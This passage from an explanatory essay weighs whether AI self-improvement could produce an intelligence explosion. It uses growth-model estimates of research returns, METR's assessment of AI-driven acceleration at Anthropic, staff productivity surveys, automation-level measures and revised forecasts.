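With r at 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the tenth comes after more than 500 years. With r at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 20.5 months, though some limit, perhaps the length of a training run, would slow them first.

By the same measure, Thorstad's semiconductor example shows surprisingly high returns to research. Over 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or about 4 doublings. Ideas became much harder to find, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings in the number of transistors. That makes r about 5, which agrees with the estimate by Davidson and colleagues for chip research. If better chips had automatically supplied more chip engineers, returns like these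 would have been more than enough to accelerate progress.

Ord has two reservations about the model. One is that it describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence, since a higher A means more copies rather than cleverer ones. He thinks this may make it a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. His other reservation concerns the sharp divide at r = 1, which depends on the assumption that the growth rate follows a power of A. If it grew with the logarithm of A instead, progress would accelerate for ever without reaching infinity at any date. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases.)

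### Estimates for AI research

Researchers estimate r for AI by comparing how much software in a field improved with how much research effort went into it. If software efficiency doubled ten times, a gain of about 1,000-fold, while research effort doubled seven times, r would be about 1.4. Forethought made this comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort. It found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which would put r above 1.

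Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reached a similar result in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research, based on historical data, run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues project that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

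How quickly the pace rises also depends on λ. Naam notes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that Chan and colleagues assume software improves about 2.6 times as fast when research labour doubles. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, whereas economists usually assume λ is at most 1.

A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. If software starts out improving at a continuous rate g, the time until the pace has risen tenfold is

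0.9 ÷ ((λ − β) × g)

The next table assumes that software improves sixfold a year at the start, which makes g about 1.8. Each entry gives the time until the pace is ten times as fast, followed by how much the software has improved by then:

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1.5 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 6 years, a trillionfold | 3 years, a millionfold | 2.1 years, 17,000-fold |
| λ = 1 | 3 years, a millionfold | 1.5 years, 1,000-fold | 1.1 years, 130-fold |
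| λ = 1.4 | 2.2 years, 19,000-fold | 1.1 years, 140-fold | 0.8 years, 32-fold |

The middle entry matches the 1.5 years that Chan and colleagues project, but the other entries run from nine months to six years. Some of them also need an implausibly large improvement in software before the pace is ten times as fast. Nobody knows how much more efficient AI software could become, but a trillionfold gain on the same chips is hard to believe. If r is only just above 1 and λ is low, the software could reach its limits before progress accelerates much.

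Chan and colleagues acknowledge substantial uncertainty in the estimates of r, which rest on limited data and a simplified model. One likely source of error is that AI researchers had far more compute each year over the period studied, so some of the progress attributed to their thinking may have come from the extra chips. Ho and Whitfill's own adjustment for this, which cuts the returns to thinking to a third, would lower r from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.4–0.6.

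The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas later found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They also fitted an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the growth model, that means β is above zero, which almost everyone accepts. A positive β makes an explosion less likely, but rules one out only if β is larger than λ.

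### Five to ten times too weak

In September 2026, Naam made a different kind of estimate. Based on the best current data, Naam thinks the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. On a simple reading, each improvement in AI now leads to a further improvement only a tenth to a fifth as large. Because these further improvements shrink so quickly, the loop adds about 11 to 25 percent to the progress that would have happened without it.

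Naam still expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of almost any other technology. He calls the estimate a "tentative calibration" and says it should change as better data appear.

Part of his evidence comes from OpenAI, where each researcher used 124 times as many tokens as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the number of experiments grows as a power of the number of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1. Doubling the number of experiments would then take about a thousand times as many tokens.

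That comparison probably understates what AI contributed. Tokens are a poor measure of labour, and some of the extra tokens may have gone into choosing or analysing experiments better, which the count of experiments doesn't show. If OpenAI's chips were already busy, even an excellent AI researcher could not have run many more experiments. In that case the low exponent would reflect a shortage of compute rather than of good ideas, though the loop would be weak either way.

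Naam also argues that OpenAI's models are less independent than their test scores suggest. By his reading of the company's data, the longest research tasks they can complete without help 80 percent of the time would take a person about 15 minutes. An Anthropic model reached the same success rate on METR programming tasks that take people three hours.

### Why the estimates differ

The projection by Chan and colleagues starts from full automation, when each gain in software immediately adds to the research workforce, while Naam's estimate uses measurements from companies where people still direct most of the research. The loop could well be too weak for an explosion today and strong enough later, and Chan and colleagues agree that AI's contribution has not yet reached the level needed.

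However, Naam doubts that full automation would be enough. He thinks extra copies of an AI let it finish more work sooner but help much less with harder problems. In Eth and Davidson's example, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. But in the experiments Naam reviews, the benefit of adding agents grows at best with the logarithm of their number, so going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 helps only as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If research as a whole worked like that, the loop would always fade, because any fixed rise in difficulty per doubling eventually outgrows a logarithm.

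Those experiments mostly give a team of agents one problem or a fixed set of tasks. A research community can also take on more problems, and an improvement to one part of a training program may be useful regardless of changes to the other parts. So the experiments may underestimate what a large workforce would add. But Trammell's limit on parallel research could make the historical estimates of r too high for a workforce that suddenly grew a thousandfold.

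The two sides also measure different things. In the growth model, a doubling in efficiency counts as progress even if it only halves the compute needed for an existing ability. Naam is asking about new abilities, which he expects will need conceptual breakthroughs. If he is right, a loop could make today's AI run on very little compute without producing anything much cleverer. But more efficient AI can also think for longer about each problem with the same compute, so the distinction between efficiency and ability is less clear than it looks.

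### When people still do part of the work

A loop may be able to sustain itself before AI does everything. Suppose that AI contributes a share s of research labour, people contribute the rest, and the two combine so that doubling the AI labour multiplies the total by 2^s. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(sλ − β), and progress accelerates if

s × r > 1

AI would need a share of 53 percent if r is 1.9, 67 percent if r is 1.5, and 83 percent if r is 1.2. If r is below 1, even full automation would not be enough.

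Partial automation might explain much of Naam's result. If Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for AI's share of its research is a fair measure of s, and r is between 1.2 and 1.9, then s × r is between 0.3 and 0.5. The loop would be two to three times too weak today, but strong enough once AI did most of the work. Naam's factor of five to ten is larger than this rough calculation gives, which could be because r is lower or because the 26 percent figure overstates how useful AI labour is.

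The formula assumes that AI can keep making up for the slower human part of the work. If every project needs some human judgement that AI can't replace, human researchers would limit the pace, much as the part of a program that can't be sped up limits the overall speedup in Amdahl's law. But the share s probably wouldn't stay fixed, because models can take over more tasks as they improve. This could carry the loop past the threshold sooner.

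*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, breaks the loop into effects that researchers can estimate separately. In a note on the paper, METR's Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill say the most uncertain effect is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Like Naam, they treat their numbers as provisional, and they call the paper's calibration "very loose".

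### A burst that fades

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that self-improvement is real but doesn't expect it to cause a fast takeoff. He still thinks AI tools are setting the field up for a year or more of rapid progress. The growth model also allows for such a burst, which could be large even if r is below 1.

Suppose automation suddenly multiplies research labour by 100, λ is 0.5 and r is only 0.7. The pace of improvement rises tenfold at first, then falls as improvements become harder to find. By the time it returns to its original level, the software has improved about 46,000-fold. This takes a little over two years, compared with six years at the original pace of sixfold a year. The first year alone brings more than four years' worth of progress at that original pace.

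In this example the loop never sustains itself, but several years of progress still happen in one. The result depends on having enough chips for the experiments, and above all on how much the extra labour helps. OpenAI's token figures, taken at face value, would suggest an exponent of 0.1. In that case, a hundred times as much labour would speed up research only 1.6 times, and there would be hardly any burst.

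## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

AI has probably helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic. The most detailed outside estimate for any AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Most other figures come from the companies themselves. The largest of these measure how productive employees feel, which is very different from how fast the models improve.

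### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could also be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared,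 with no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend, though a trend over a single year still rests on few models.

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which doesn't account for whether the index measures the right thing. The index favours well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later rate look better by comparison. But the index has sometimes understated how much new models could do in practice, and some of the growth rates METR looked at had risen again recently.

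This finding bears on premise 4, that improvements take time and get harder. If difficulty had grown faster than Anthropic's ability to deal with it, progress should have slowed. But a doubling is far from an intelligence explosion. To fit a year of progress into a month, the company would have to move 12 times as fast as before, and it took a year to become about twice as fast.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

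Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

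Anthropic showed METR internal benchmark scores, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests, and METR described the information it received as relatively narrow. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

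Much of the hidden evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together, and METR's own team still disagreed about it at the end. Most of those who worked on the project nevertheless came to believe the speed-up was about twofold. Their conclusion is somewhat more convincing because METR had expected otherwise. It thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute.

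### Is AI the cause?

A company's progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. The most obvious is bigger training runs, but METR is confident that this was not the reason, because Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster when its progress did. Compute presumably kept growing, though, so the result doesn't show how much progress AI could make on a fixed stock of chips, as the software loop requires.

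METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If it is right, AI raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 plus 80 percent of the extra 0.9), and other causes account for the rest. METR thinks those other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four public measures of progress, then tested how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April 2026, which Epoch AI traced to reasoning models. People can produce an acceleration like that without much help from AI, by inventing better training methods.

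A larger model can also speed up progress temporarily. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed a larger model among the likelier explanations for the quick rise in benchmark scores in early 2026. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. If so, Anthropic had brought forward some future progress and could not keep up the rate. Todd did not think that more productive researchers were the cause. METR's data on training compute and the further gains later in the year are now evidence against size explaining most of the rise.

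If METR is right about the cause, the finding casts some doubt on premises 2 and 3. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August, on the company's most-used internal platform alone. None of them could replace a good researcher, and METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training. Yet together, under human direction, they sped up the whole company. Evidently a machine can matter by making a research community faster, even before it can outdo one.

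METR also looked for obstacles that might soon stop the acceleration, which is the other half of premise 4. It saw no significant ones over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. But METR is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the obstacles changed several times as it got more information. The analysis behind the conclusion is also among the parts that Anthropic redacted.

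### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees report a far larger effect. In informal polls on the company's Slack, those who used its most capable unreleased model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported about half that a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

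People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes the clearest demonstration, a 2025 trial by METR. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but they had actually taken 19 percent longer with it. The trial used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is little guide to AI's effect now. The programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to be wary of any poll that asks people how much AI speeds them up.

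Anthropic's earlier surveys had similar problems. In March 2026 the company asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output with Mythos Preview to their output with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the true gain was probably somewhat lower but that the overall claim is plausible. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different staff survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report. METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and their framing, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about risk.

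Even if the 12-fold figure is accurate for the tasks employees had in mind, it could produce only a doubling, because of two limits from earlier sections. One is Amdahl's law. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at work that used to fill 80 percent of their week, and the other 20 percent takes as long as before, they finish the week's work 3.8 times as fast.

The other limit is that faster staff still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research guesses that if a company's employees did everything four times as fast, AI progress would be only 1.75 times as fast. Its rule gives a higher figure, 2.15 times, for research with the same chips. The difference makes sense if about a third of progress comes from growing compute, which faster employees don't speed up.

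The table applies both limits to a 12-fold gain, using Redwood Research's rule and the assumption about compute:

| Share of the old working week that AI speeds up 12 times | Speed of all the staff's work | Pace of software research | Pace of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Every row of the table ends within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the employees' answers are consistent with METR's estimate. The exponents behind the table are guesses, though, so it can't show that the employees are right. The poll describes work with the newest model in October, while the benchmark trend covers a year in which people mostly used weaker models. If the latest gains are real, some of their effect may only appear in models that Anthropic hasn't finished yet.

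Employees may also count work that was not worth doing before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Probably nobody would have spent four years on it without AI, so counting the job as four years of progress would be misleading.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code without accounting for quality.

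Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. As a simple illustration, suppose coding makes up a third of research, and research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of that share. Eight times the code would then produce 8^(1/3), or 2, times the research. If coding made up only a fifth, it would produce about 1.5 times the research.

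Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. Its weakest part is the assumption about code quality. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on how good Claude's code is, though many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. AI may also write more lines of code than a person would for the same job.

Outside the AI companies, finished software has increased much less than code has. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, while software releases rose by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. If research progress responded to code as releases did, an eightfold increase in code would make research about 1.7 times as fast.

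That number is close to METR's, but releases are an imperfect stand-in for research. A team may put more into each release instead of publishing more often. Downloads also depend on how much new software people want, whereas an AI company can readily use any code that makes training cheaper. The study supports one part of premise 4, that some steps take time however fast the others become, but it doesn't show how long those steps take in AI research.

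### How much of the research does AI lead?

Anthropic also tries to measure directly how much of its research is done by AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes this as one of three measures that should help the public follow AI development. The company went through internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement.

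In August 2026, 26 percent of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February. At this level AI "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction. None of it had reached AL5.

The rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is striking, but the measure is a prototype, and both the work and the ratings come from Claude models. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the value. If Claude leads a thousand routine repairs while people spend the month on one decision about how to train the next model, the repairs could dominate the count even if the decision matters more.

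The zero at AL5 matters as much to premise 2 as the 26 percent. The argument about copies is strongest when a developer can start a thousand copies and leave them to work. At AL4, each copy still needs some supervision, so the number of supervisors limits how many copies are useful. Anthropic expects human review to become a similar bottleneck for code if people can't read it as quickly as Claude writes it.

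### Can it choose what to do next?

People at Anthropic still mostly choose the goals, but Claude can work very fast once it has one. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program run about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The task suits AI unusually well because timing the program shows immediately whether a change has helped.

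Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether Claude's next step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

With 129 cases, the margin of error is about 8 or 9 points, so only the second result is clearly better than chance. But Anthropic chose only moments when the human decision left room for improvement, so a model could win most of these comparisons and still be a worse researcher overall. The improvement between models is more informative than either score, and it suggests that their judgement is improving along with their other abilities.

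### Fifteen minutes or three hours?

According to OpenAI's internal data, its models completed 86 percent of research tasks without help when the task would take a person less than 15 minutes, and did worse on longer ones. Naam contrasts these short tasks with the three-hour programming tasks that an Anthropic model can handle in METR's tests, and argues that benchmarks make AI look more independent than it is in real work.

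He is probably right about the direction, but the size of the gap means little because the tasks are different. A benchmark task comes with everything needed to solve it and a fixed test of success, while a researcher at OpenAI may give a vague instruction, leave out something that colleagues all know, or change the goal halfway through. A researcher may also step in just to save a few minutes, so needing help isn't the same as failing. A job that takes an employee 15 minutes could take a newcomer hours, because the employee already knows the project well. The comparison also uses two different companies' models.

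Other METR work supports Naam's general point. METR's *Notes* summarises a March 2026 study of code changes that AI agents wrote and that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. Code can pass its tests and still be hard to read or cause trouble later.

Anthropic's figures look better than OpenAI's. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up from 26 percent six months before. In one session, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Here too, a Claude model judged whether each session succeeded, using only the session's record, so the figure doesn't account for faults that engineers discovered later.

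A harder test is to give AI a whole research project. In a "shadow evaluation", an AI system works on the question behind an unpublished paper, so it can't have read the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each of two papers, and the evaluators rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and good human researchers also have work rejected. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, including Opus 5.0, Opus 5.5 and, in November 2026, Fable 5.2, so the result may already be out of date.

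Premise 2 describes an AI as good as a human researcher. An AI that needs help with a fair share of 20-minute tasks, or can't produce an acceptable paper in six days, is not yet that good. This helps the sceptics less than it might seem to, because if AI can double a company's pace while it still fails such tests, it could do considerably more once it passes them.

### The forecasts move

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters brought forward their dates for advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published an update on 10 November. The forecasters who wrote it now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI development a lot. Before the update, the forecaster with the earliest date gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasting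 group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

The AI Futures Project also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, which is soon after its date for automated researchers. The forecasters evidently think a sudden jump is quite likely, which contradicts the conclusion of the sceptic's argument as well as its timing. However, their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast doesn't independently confirm measurements like METR's. If those measurements are wrong, the forecast dates should be later.

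Others were surprised too. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Redwood Research had earlier thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff were really working four times as fast. It tentatively said that if they were, its median estimate for the arrival of fully automated coding would fall from four years away to 1.3 years.

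Some of the new forecasts do little more than extrapolate a trend. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd as observing that if the trend in Anthropic's automation figures continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the trend covers only a few months, and the last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) changed his mind for a different reason. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called himself "moderately bearish" about the short term. AI companies were paying experts to teach their models, one by one, skills that a person could pick up on the job, such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could figure out how to build that ability into a machine, a problem people had worked on for most of a century.

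Less than a year later, AI's successes in mathematics had convinced him that AI research could advance quickly without such a machine, mostly through persistence. If he is right, AI can weaken premise 4 simply by doing enough work, even if it never has the kind of idea he was waiting for in 2025.

Some sceptics remain unpersuaded for reasons that don't depend on the evidence. Steven Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a kind of AI nobody has invented yet, so faster progress in language models would not change his view much. Nathan Lambert already expected AI tools to bring a year or more of rapid progress, but no fast takeoff afterwards, and a doubling fits that expectation well.

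Naam's estimate of the loop's strength implies that AI adds roughly 11 to 25 percent to the pace of progress. If METR's central figures are right, AI adds about 70 percent, and Naam was too pessimistic about Anthropic. But if the true speed-up is 1.3 times, at the bottom of METR's range, and AI causes 80 percent of it, then AI adds 24 percent, which is within Naam's range.
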